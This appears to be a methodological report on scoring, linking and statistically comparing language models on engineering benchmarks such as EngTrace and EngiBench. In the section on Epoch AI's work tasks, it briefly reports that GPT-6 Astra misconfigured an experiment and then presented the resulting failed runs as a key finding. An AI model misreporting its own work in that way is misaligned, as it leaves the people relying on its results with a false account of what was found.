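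For models near the maximum score, scoring conventions account for many of the points still lost. The top five models lost 231 points across 11,250 responses. Of these, 71 were for responses without a readable final answer and 38 were for answers within 0.2% of the reference value that lacked the exact digits the question prescribed, together 47% of the lost points.

Yet when Gull and colleagues halved or doubled the checker's tolerance, no two models with significantly different scores swapped places. Most accepted answers are so close to the reference that the tolerance rarely matters. Leaving out the unreadable responses had a much larger effect and moved GLM-5.3 from seventh to first. How a benchmark treats unreadable responses may therefore matter more than whether it uses a tolerance of 1% or 2%.

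The models rank differently on the derivation measures. Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest coverage but ranks ninth on flags, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the fewest flags and ranks fifth on coverage. The rank correlation with final-answer accuracy is about 0.81 for coverage and 0.64 for flags.

Part of this reflects how the models write. Qwen3-235B shows about ten checkable calculations per response, compared with three or four for most of the others, so it has more chances to be flagged. Dividing the share of flagged answers by the number of calculations per response gives 2.3 per 100 calculations for Qwen3-235B, 2.7 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.9 for gpt-oss-20b. On that rough measure, Qwen3-235B moves from last place to the middle, level with GPT-5.4 mini. Even combined with a judge that checked the remaining steps, the flags caught only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in correct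 answers.

Coverage has a different weakness: it rewards following the reference solution. A program looks for each intermediate value to within 0.5%, and a judge labels any that the program can't find as reached, not needed or missing. Only values the response reached earn credit. Suppose the reference solution for the beam first calculates EI as 1.6 × 10⁷ N·m². A response that substitutes all the numbers in one line never states this value and loses credit, even if the judge labels it not needed. Response C makes a false claim about clamped ends, but it would still get full coverage if it stated the same intermediate values as response A.

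At the top of the table, Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when the score counts only the values the program found. The lead is no longer significant when the score excludes values the judge considered unnecessary for each model's own method. A model with high coverage shows more of the expected working, but it doesn't necessarily reason better.

Coverage is more informative for wrong answers because it can show how far a model got. The four lowest-scoring models still stated roughly half of the intermediate values in their wrong answers, while chance matches would account for at most 17.5%. For some of these models, about a quarter of the wrong answers contained every intermediate value. Experts read 137 wrong answers from four models and found that calculation slips were the most common cause of error for each model.

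### New items and new scoring in EngiBench

In EngiBench, the problems and the scoring change together. Level 1 problems need a single formula, and Level 2 problems need several steps. Zhou and colleagues score both by matching the answer to a reference. Level 3 consists of 43 open-ended problems from student modelling competitions, such as planning the use of pens on a sheep farm when the number and timing of births are uncertain. Zhou and colleagues started with nearly 1,000 competition problems and kept only those with official scoring criteria.

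To build the rubrics, a language model sorted the official criteria under four headings, each worth up to 10 points: extracting information, reasoning within the field, balancing competing objectives, and handling uncertainty. Two reviewers checked every rubric, and winners of major prizes in such competitions settled disagreements. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the responses, and human annotators adjusted the scores.

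Sixteen models averaged 82.9% on Level 1, 66.6% on Level 2 and 5.37 out of 10 on Level 3, where human solutions averaged 8.73. The human average shows that high scores are possible on Level 3. But we can infer little about how much harder Level 3 is than Level 2 by comparing 66.6% with 5.37, because the two scales differ.

A model's rank is easier to interpret. Most models that did well on the closed questions in Levels 1 and 2 also did well on the open questions in Level 3, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did better on Level 3 than their earlier results would suggest. Llama 4 Maverick did well on the closed questions but came fifteenth of sixteen on the open ones, behind two models with only 7 billion parameters. On one problem, Llama 4 Maverick got 0 for balancing objectives because it didn't analyze trade-offs, while GPT-4.1 got 7.5.

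One possible explanation is that the automatic judges marked Llama 4 down for its style. This can be checked because Zhou and colleagues also published purely automatic and purely human scores for Level 3. The table gives a selection, with ranks among the sixteen models in brackets.

| Model | Automatic | Automatic, then adjusted by people | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.05 (1) | 7.11 (1) | 7.21 (1) |
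| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.00 (5) | 6.20 (5) | 6.06 (7) |
| GLM-4-32B | 5.86 (7) | 5.62 (8) | 5.76 (8) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 5.76 (8) | 5.97 (7) | 6.07 (6) |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.08 (10) | 4.83 (12) | 4.82 (12) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.81 (14) | 3.77 (15) | 3.94 (15) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 3.78 (15) | 4.04 (14) | 4.11 (14) |

Human graders ranked Llama 4 almost the same as the automatic judges did, so the judges did not cause its fall. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which served as judges, both scored slightly lower with automatic grading than with human grading, so they did not inflate their own results. Across the sixteen models, automatic and human scores differed by 0.17 points on average and by 0.33 at most. The two rankings order 7 of 120 pairs differently and have a rank correlation of 0.97.

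For comparison, rewording the Level 3 problems while keeping the grading the same reverses 6 of the 120 pairs. Replacing people with judges therefore changed this ranking about as much as rewording the problems did, and far less than switching formulas changed SWE-fficiency's. But the judges and the people all used the same rubric, so the scores don't show how a different rubric would affect the ranking.

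Two explanations for Llama 4's result remain. It may be bad at open-ended problems, or it may leave out the trade-offs and uncertainties that the rubric scores unless the question asks for them. Adding the rubric's headings to the question would help tell these explanations apart. A similar change, using a prompt modelled on the rubric, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on TPS-CalcBench.

Changing only the problems can also shift the gaps between models a great deal. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the Level 2 problems as pure mathematics and kept the scoring the same. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% on reworded engineering problems to 79.2% on the mathematical versions. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 37.3% to 69.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed by only a few points. All sixteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may no longer struggle to extract the mathematics from a description.

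### A benchmark index and real work tasks

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. In the group's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models from late 2026 on tasks from the group's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the group's standard for its employees.

The index and the work tasks differ in both items and scoring, so this contrast can't be attributed to either one. Automatic tests may miss faults that a colleague would notice. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier test of the same kind, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small an output limit, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch's tasks also include graphic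 design and research planning, which may be harder for models than the questions in most benchmarks.

An overall index can hide such differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Hong and colleagues report that the two models tied at 65% on Epoch's work tasks.

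That tie is weak evidence that the two models are equally good. The test had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If each model's scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, independently of the other's, the 95% interval for the difference between them would be about ± 17 points.

The 65% also depends on partial credit, because it is the average share of rubric items that a model's work met. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if its work met every item. Hong and colleagues write that the work on every task would be rejected or revised if a person had submitted it. An all-or-nothing rule would give Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 0% each for the same work.

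## Putting two benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's index combines scores in different units. Comparing 88% on one engineering benchmark with 4.2 out of 5 on another poses the same problem. Quick methods use only the published scores, but better ones require models that were tested on both benchmarks or questions that appear in both.

### Five shortcuts

In this invented example, models K, L, M and N score 90%, 80%, 70% and 40% on an accuracy benchmark. They score 4.0, 4.4, 3.8 and 3.0 on another benchmark, which uses a rubric scale from 1 to 5. K is ahead on accuracy and L on the rubric. The table shows the average of the two results under five methods, before and after a fifth model, R, is added. R scores 85% and 2.0, so it does well on closed questions and badly on open ones, much as Llama 4 Maverick did on EngiBench.

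| Method | K, four models | L, four models | K, with R | L, with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of maximum | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Min–max scaling | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Standard score | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Win rate | 83% | 83% | 88% | 75% |

Percentage of maximum sets the lowest possible score to 0 and the highest to 100. It is the only one of the five that doesn't depend on which other models took part. But it converts L's lead of 0.4 rubric points to 10 percentage points, which exactly cancels K's lead in accuracy. Nothing about the two benchmarks shows that these leads are equally large. If the judge hardly ever gives a 1 or a 2, for example, 0.4 points is a bigger lead than 10 percentage points suggests.

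Min–max scaling gives the best model on each benchmark a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, combines scores from four competitions this way. The method assumes that the gap between the best and worst models means the same on every benchmark. R's low rubric score widens that gap from 1.4 to 2.4 points, so L's scaled lead on the rubric shrinks and K overtakes L in the combined score, although neither model's raw scores have changed.

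A standard score is a model's distance from the group's mean divided by the group's standard deviation. Comparing standard scores assumes that the models differ equally in ability on both benchmarks. R reverses the order for the same reason as before.

Average rank and win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, use only the order of the models. They ignore the size of the differences and change as models join, as *fev-bench* (2025) notes about win rates. When R joins, it comes between K and L on accuracy, which moves L down a place and breaks the tie. Missing results can also distort win rates. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three datasets. Its average is 0.6, below a rival with 0.8 on all three, but rises to 0.9 if its developer leaves out the third dataset.

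A saturated benchmark, on which every model scores close to the maximum, can distort the average even more. Suppose the original four models also take a test of 500 easy questions, and K gets 490 right, L 493, M 492 and N 491. Min–max scaling stretches the three-question gap between K and L across the whole range from 0 to 1. K's average falls to 0.57 and M's rises to 0.61, so M overtakes K by getting two more easy questions right, even though K leads M by 20 points on the accuracy test. Standard scores produce the same reversal. With percentage of maximum, K stays ahead of M, but its lead shrinks from 12.5 points to 8.2 because the easy test makes up a third of the average and the models' scores on it hardly differ.

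### Linking through shared models or shared items

Testing agencies have worked on this problem for about a century because they need several versions of an exam to prevent cheating, and the versions are never equally hard. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the methods they use to express scores from one test on the scale of another.

The simplest way to put two tests on one scale is to give both to the same group. This is often impractical with people, because they get tired and learn from the first test. A language model that starts each question afresh doesn't have these problems, so running the same models on both benchmarks is the natural way to link them.

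Linear linking then matches scores that lie equally many standard deviations from the group's mean. If μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation, a score x on test X corresponds to

l(x) = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)

on test Y. Suppose the shared models average 80 with a standard deviation of 8 on an accuracy test, and 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4 on a rubric scale. A score of 88 is one standard deviation above the mean, so it maps to 4.0 + (0.4/8) × 8 = 4.4.

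The linked score of 4.4 means only that 4.4 is as far above average among these models on the rubric benchmark as 88 is on the accuracy benchmark. It does not predict what the model would get on the rubric benchmark. Predicting that score requires multiplying the last term by the correlation between the two tests. If the correlation is 0.7, the best linear prediction is 4.28, and about 95% of models with an accuracy of 88 would score between 3.7 and 4.8.

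The line itself is also uncertain when few models are shared. For roughly normal scores, n shared models, a correlation ρ, and a score z standard deviations from the mean, its standard error is

σ_Y √[(1 − ρ)(2 + (1 + ρ)z²)/n].

With ten shared models, this gives 4.4 ± 0.26 at the 95% level. Forty would halve the interval.

When no model has taken both benchmarks, a set of questions that all the models answer, called anchor items, can link the two. Suppose one group of models averages 70 (SD 10) on X and 60 (SD 12) on the anchor items. Another group averages 66 (SD 12) on the anchor items and 3.8 (SD 0.5) on Y. A score of 80 on X is one standard deviation above the first group's mean, which corresponds to 72 on the anchor items. In the second group, 72 is half a standard deviation above the mean, which corresponds to 4.05 on Y. Ignoring the anchor items would give 4.3, because this treats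 the two groups as equally able.

Anchor items must represent both tests and be scored the same way in each. The problems that EngiBench took from SuperGPQA could serve as anchors only if they were rescored by a single rule. Anchor items should also be about equally hard, relative to the other items, in both settings. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) links translated benchmarks to their English versions through the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. Some models may have seen public anchor items in training, a risk that secure exams avoid.

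### Why linked scores are not interchangeable

Two tests can be equated only if the tests and the conversion between their scores meet certain conditions. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* discusses four that later writers credit to a 1980 book by the psychometrician Frederic Lord: the tests measure the same construct, and the conversion is symmetric, equitable, and the same for every population. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, also require the tests to be equally reliable. An exact-match engineering benchmark and a rubric-graded one easily meet one of these five conditions but will usually fail the other four.

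Putting two benchmarks on one scale assumes that they measure the same construct. Exact match checks whether a model gets the right value, while a rubric may also reward stated assumptions, a plausibility check and clear presentation. Models scored on both benchmarks allow a rough test of the assumption. Noise lowers the correlation between their scores on benchmarks X and Y, and dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability of X × reliability of Y) estimates the correlation without noise. A result well below 1 means that the benchmarks measure partly different things.

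**Equal reliability.** Reliability here is the share of the variance between models that isn't noise. If the accuracy test has 1,000 independent questions, the sampling error on a score of 80 is about 1.3 points. With a standard deviation of 8 points between models, its reliability is about 0.975. Rubric benchmarks tend to have fewer tasks because grading is expensive. With 50 tasks and a standard deviation of one point across tasks, the sampling error is 0.14 points and the reliability is about 0.875, before counting any noise from the judge. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.7 for sampling error gives 0.7/√(0.975 × 0.875) = 0.76, so noise explains only a small part of the disagreement.

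The conversion must be symmetric, meaning that converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score. Linear linking meets this requirement, converting 88 to 4.4 and 4.4 back to 88, whereas prediction converts 88 to 4.28 and 4.28 back to 83.9.

**Equity** requires that a test-taker of any ability have no reason to prefer one test over the other. But a model that often reaches the right number by a false derivation, like response C, does better under exact match, while one that rounds too early, like response B, does better under the rubric. Unequal reliability also undermines equity, because a weak model has a better chance of a lucky high score on the noisier test.

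**Population invariance** means that the conversion should be the same whichever group of models produced it. Dorans and Holland measure violations by the root-mean-square difference between the subgroup conversions and the conversion for the whole group. A small check is possible with the six TPS-CalcBench models that have published figures for both the share of answers within 1% and the rubric score. Linking the two measures with all six models converts 30% to a rubric score of 64. Without Gemini 3 Flash, by far the weakest model, 30% converts to 68. At 10%, the rubric score is 43 with all six models and 50 without Gemini 3 Flash, although 10% is far below the range of the other five. This is a favourable case because both scores come from the same benchmark.

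Moses adds that both tests should use the same conditions, including the same scoring procedure, which an exact-match and a rubric-graded benchmark by definition do not share. Critics have called such requirements impractical or even impossible, and Moses treats them as goals that no real test meets perfectly. Two versions of EngTrace, built from the same templates and scored by the same checker, could come close. Linking an exact-match benchmark to a rubric-graded one can at best produce comparable scores, whose meaning depends on the group of models used to link them.

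### Item response theory

Linear linking uses only total scores. Item response theory instead estimates how hard each item is and how able each model is, on the same scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model of ability θ answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has an even chance of solving the item. The discrimination a sets how steeply that probability rises with ability near b. If the beam item has b = 0 and a = 1.5, a model with θ = 1 has an 82% chance of solving it. On a harder item with b = 2 and the same discrimination, that model's chance is 18%.

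These parameters depend on the scoring rule as well as the question. Response B fails under EngTrace's tolerance but passes under a 2% tolerance, so the looser rule would lower the beam item's difficulty, b.

Because the formula depends only on a(θ − b), the ability scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 1 to every θ and every b changes no probability. Two benchmarks fitted separately therefore end up on different scales, and aligning them again requires shared models. Each shared model has one estimate of θ from each benchmark, and the linear formula above converts the estimates from one benchmark to the other's scale.

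Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used this method to join separately fitted parts of the same benchmark, using results from more than 3,000 language models. They added a third parameter to allow for guessing. Between 23% and 31% of the language models moved by more than ten places when ranked by estimated ability instead of accuracy. Their benchmarks cover common sense, school mathematics and general knowledge, and few engineering benchmarks have results from nearly as many models. A complicated statistical model can give badly wrong results with too little data. Li and colleagues found that an earlier method, which estimated up to 15 abilities per language model from 395 models, fitted poorly on all five benchmarks.

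For rubric items, the graded response model replaces the single difficulty with a threshold for each level above the lowest:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k))).

A rubric from 1 to 5 might have discrimination a = 1.5 and thresholds of −2, −1, 0.5 and 2 for levels 2 to 5. A model with ability θ = 1 then reaches at least level 2 with probability 0.99, level 3 with 0.95, level 4 with 0.68 and level 5 with 0.18. Its expected score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, or 3.80. Since right/wrong items and rubric items can share one θ, an analyst can fit both benchmarks together, provided that both measure the same ability.

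### Adding the judge's severity

A strict judge makes every level harder to reach. The simplest way to model this is to subtract a severity s from the ability, so θ − b_k becomes θ − b_k − s. In the example, a judge with s = 0.5 would give an expected score of 3.48 and one with s = −0.5 would give 4.11. The gap of 0.63 is close to the 0.70 between ERI's strictest and most lenient judges. For a very strong model with θ = 4, the gap between the same two judges shrinks to 0.08 because both give nearly everything a 5, so subtracting a constant from every score would not model severity correctly.

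Judges' severity can be estimated only if they grade some of the same responses. Otherwise, a low average could mean a strict judge or bad answers. The judge's prompt also affects scores, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* fits a separate discrimination parameter and set of thresholds for each prompt version.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used a related model, the many-facet Rasch model, which compares each level with the next one up:

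log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c.

Here θ_i is the quality of text i, ρ_r the severity of judge r, δ_d the difficulty of scoring high on criterion d, and τ_c the threshold between levels c and c + 1. They fitted the model to the scores that 17 small open-weight judges gave 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, and separately to human scores for the same summaries.

Even after allowing for severity, the judges' estimates of summary quality had a correlation of only 0.37 with the human estimates. With only the larger judges and the expert human raters, the rank correlation was 0.69. The remaining errors were also in different places. In ratings of whether a summary was consistent with its source, 75% of cases counted as hard for the judges and 51% for people.

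A severity parameter therefore corrects a judge that is uniformly strict, but a judge like GPT-5.4, whose strictness depended on the kind of work, needs a separate severity for each kind. The parameter also can't supply the deduction a judge should have made for a false rule it failed to detect.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Most benchmarks publish only total scores, so nobody outside can fit a model to the individual items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by treating each benchmark as if it were one item:

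score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope of the benchmark's curve. This is the two-parameter formula with an average score in place of a probability. Giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 fixes the scale.

The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Every model had results on at least four benchmarks. The scoring rules included exact match, pass rates, the share of tasks resolved and, for one writing benchmark, a mean rubric score. The formula treats every score as a number between 0 and 1.

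GPT-5 had an estimated capability of 2.65 and GPT-4o 1.77. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, the formula would predict scores of 88% for GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-4o. The formula can also convert a score on one benchmark into an expected score on another. A score of 88% on this benchmark implies a capability of about 2.66, which would correspond to 58% on a harder benchmark with D = 2.5 and α = 2.

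Ho and colleagues report that the curves explain 86% of the variance in scores. The mean squared error of 0.0098 corresponds to a typical prediction error of about 10 percentage points, which is more than the gap between most leading models. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted as well as the S-shaped curve. They also re-estimated the pace of progress 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. The scale is therefore fairly robust for long-run trends, which they built it to measure, but much less precise for choosing between two similar models.

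The main assumption is that one number, C_m, captures a model's capability. Every curve rises with C_m, so the formula predicts the same ranking of models on every benchmark. It can accommodate a stricter scoring rule that lowers scores in line with ability, because a higher D_b or a different slope α_b absorbs the change. But when a rule reorders the models, as the two speed formulas did for the same SWE-fficiency patches, no choice of D_b and α_b can reproduce the new order, and the reordering is treated as error.

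Some of the errors had a clear pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where models work out where a picture was taken. Several Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability has more than one dimension and defend the single number as the simplest version to try first.

### Tests of the single scale in 2026

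Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a similarly dominant factor across twelve benchmarks, using 96 model configurations with complete results. Both studies took their data from the same leaderboard, Artificial Analysis, so they aren't independent confirmations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an older study of 29 models that found three factors, the largest of which explained only 33% of the variance that the tests shared.

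Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to predict scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis. The targets were four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work, which are closer to engineering practice than the knowledge tests in the set. A plain average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the left-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with linear prediction methods, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. One number captures most of the differences between models, partly because newer models are better at everything. Release date alone explained half the variance in the main factor, so that factor is less useful to a buyer choosing between models of the same age.

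*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single capability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-axis model predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. But the data also included human test-takers, who do very well on puzzles that are hard for models and poorly on science questions that are easy for them. A single scale can't fit both patterns, so the four-axis model's advantage would probably be smaller with data from models alone. Estimating the extra axes also requires more data than exist. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different axes until the analysts added assumptions about how people and successive model versions should rank. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

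Another criticism is that the results depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues admit that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested this on 148 benchmarks by listing some of them several times with identical scores. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking when all benchmarks had equal weight, but only 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight. Sharing weight did not improve predictions of results on benchmarks left out of the fit. An engineering index would need a similar safeguard if it included benchmarks that share questions.

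*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions and found that models with similar accuracy often succeeded on different questions. Part of the pattern depended on what the correct answer was, for example "Yes" or "No". Across four benchmarks, such patterns were stronger when answers were scored by the option's letter than by its text. A model's estimated ability can therefore include a preference for certain answers, and the scoring rule affects how much.

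Epoch AI has addressed the problem of specialised models by adding narrower scales. It now calculates its general index from 41 benchmarks and publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. The same approach could work for the rest of engineering, but it needs models with results on several benchmarks. ERI and EngTrace have almost no tested models in common, so linking them would first require running the same models on both.

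## Running and reporting a fair comparison

Comparing the same models on two benchmarks can still mislead if the settings differed or if someone picked the comparison after seeing the scores. A fair comparison takes eight steps in order: state the claim, choose the models, fix their versions and settings, save every response, score all the responses under each rule, hand-grade a sample, test the differences item by item, and report the results by type of task.

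### The claim and the models

A testable claim specifies the models, the kind of task and the result that would refute it. For example, "At the same settings, model A solves more beam and frame problems than model B, under both a 2% tolerance and our rubric" would be refuted if model B solved more under either scoring rule, whereas "Model A is better at engineering" is too vague to test.

Preregistration, which means writing down the claim and the analysis before the run, stops an analyst from searching many comparisons for a favourable one. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, endorses it.

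Comparing two models requires testing only those two, but comparing how two scoring rules rank models requires testing many more. No tested model should also serve as a judge or have helped to develop the scoring. Gull and colleagues followed this rule for EngTrace's main test, so they excluded GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Unmatched settings

EngTrace shows how much a single setting can matter. At their providers' defaults, three of its eleven models didn't reason before answering, although they could. Seven of the other eight did so on nearly every question. Gull and colleagues ran the three again at medium reasoning effort, with the same questions and scoring. (They calculated the changes from unrounded scores.)

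| Model | Default | Medium effort | Change (95% interval) | Median tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.852 | 0.969 | +0.118 (0.082 to 0.156) | 632, then 1,256 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.872 | 0.942 | +0.070 (0.049 to 0.092) | 797, then 5,556 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.878 | 0.917 | +0.038 (0.023 to 0.056) | 653, then 1,485 |

GPT-5.4 mini rose from tenth place to fifth, and 8 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. Halving the answer tolerance reversed only one pair, and doubling it reversed two. Anyone who compares two benchmarks without accounting for reasoning effort could therefore mistake an effect of the settings for an effect of the scoring rule.

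The last column shows that token use at "medium" effort varied by model. Gemma 4 26B used more than four times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 mini. The provider of Muse Glimmer 30B also capped its output at half the token limit of the other models. A report should give the tokens used as well as the name of the setting.

The International Network advises using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, but lets the purpose of the comparison decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings. A buyer who plans to tune these for the chosen model may want to tune them for every model before comparing. The tuning then has to use different items from the final test. The guidance suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but a benchmark with 101 tasks would then have only 20 to 30 for the final test. A score of 60% on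 25 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about ±19 points, so it would be better to tune on tasks from another source.

The company that runs an open model can also affect its score, since it may compress the model or limit the length of its input. GLM-5.3's responses in EngTrace came from eight providers. One of them, AkashML, returned 11 of its 15 responses without a readable answer. The cause was probably hard questions rather than a fault at AkashML, since its accuracy was only 0.020 below the model's average on the same templates. Checking this requires a record of which provider answered each question.

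### Saving and scoring the responses

For each attempt, the tester should save the full response, the item's number, the exact model version, the provider, the settings and the reason the response ended. Empty responses, refusals and failed connections need separate labels because benchmarks treat them differently. The tester should also save the judge's full output and the exact version identifier of the scoring code.

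Saved responses can be rescored under another rule without rerunning the models. For example, EngTrace's checker ignores plus and minus signs. When Gull and colleagues made it check signs, GLM-5.3-Flash's score fell from 0.972 to 0.942, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 0.988 to 0.985, and 6 of the 55 model pairs changed order.

To compare two benchmarks, the tester scores the responses from each with both exact match and a rubric. This works only for items that can be scored both ways, which excludes open-ended design tasks. The prompt should also ask for everything that is scored under either method, such as units or stated assumptions.

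In this invented example, each entry is model A's pass rate minus model B's, in percentage points.

| | 2% tolerance | Rubric, at least 7 of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Items from benchmark X | +6 | −2 |
| Items from benchmark Y | +4 | −3 |

If X publishes only tolerance scores and Y only rubric scores, readers see model A lead by 6 points on one benchmark and trail by 3 on the other. The full table shows that most of this 9-point swing comes from the scoring rule. Changing the rule alone moves the gap by 7 or 8 points, and changing the items alone moves it by 1 or 2.

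Experts then grade a random sample of each model's responses without knowing which model wrote them, so the tester can correct the scores for the judge's errors.

### The uncertainty of one score

For right/wrong scoring, a score p on n independent tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 60% on 101 tasks, this is 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 60% ± 9.6 points.

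That interval describes how the model would do on similar tasks that the benchmark could have contained. A claim about these 101 tasks alone is less uncertain, because only the model's variation between attempts remains. The 2026 report AI 800-3 from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes these two quantities and explains why each needs its own interval.

Repeating each task reduces the variation between attempts but not the variation between tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a model whose chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks. Averaging K attempts per task then multiplies the variance of the mean score by (1 + 2/K)/3. With 101 tasks, the confidence interval is ±9.8 points for one attempt per task, ±7.3 for three and ±5.6 for an unlimited number. Treating three attempts at each task as 303 separate tasks would wrongly give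 ±5.6 instead of ±7.3.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, is a poor way to remove this noise because it can change the score itself. In another of Miller's examples, a model's average rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero because the model now always gets right every question it used to answer correctly more than half the time.

Related items cause the same problem as repeated attempts. If items come in groups of m and scores within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For EngTrace's groups of 15, an assumed correlation of 0.5 gives a design effect of 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8, so the 2,250 responses carry as much information as about 2,250/8 = 281 independent ones. At a score of 60%, the 95% interval is ±5.7 points, compared with ±2.0 if all the responses were independent.

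The assumed correlation of 0.5 is high but realistic. Comparing EngTrace's published intervals with those expected from 2,250 independent problems gives design effects from about 2 for Claude Sonnet 5 to about 9 for GLM-5.3. A design effect of about 9 corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.6.

Miller found similar effects in other benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the correct confidence intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

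### Testing the difference between models

Two models that answer the same items tend to find the same ones hard. A paired test uses this by comparing them item by item. Suppose both models try 101 tasks, with these results:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 43 | 18 |
| A fails | 6 | 34 |

A solves 61 tasks and B solves 49, a lead of 11.9 points. If an analyst knows only the two totals and treats them as independent, the interval for the lead is ±13.6 points, which includes zero. The paired calculation uses the b = 18 tasks that only A solves and the c = 6 that only B solves:

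standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 4.7 points.

The same responses now give a lead of 11.9 ± 9.2 points. McNemar's exact test uses only the 24 tasks on which the models' results differ. If the models were equally good, each task would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 18 to 6 would occur 2.3% of the time.

When items are grouped, the group should be the unit of comparison. Gull and colleagues averaged each model's scores within every template and took the difference between the two models. They then flipped the signs of these 150 differences at random, 100,000 times, to see how often chance would produce an average difference as large as the one observed. After correction for multiple comparisons, this test found a significant difference in 36 of EngTrace's 55 pairs of models. McNemar's test, which treats all 2,250 problems as independent,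 found one in 45.

The correction is needed because 55 tests at the usual 5% level would produce nearly three false positives on average if all eleven models were equally good. Holm's method orders the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/55, the next with 0.05/54, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Even with only three models, and so three pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, or about 1.7%, so the 2.3% result above would not be significant if it were the smallest. It would be significant if A against B had been the only comparison planned.

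A less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared real. It suits a broad search for differences that someone will check later. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies either method to every pair, so a user can't correct only for the comparisons they chose to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models at once.

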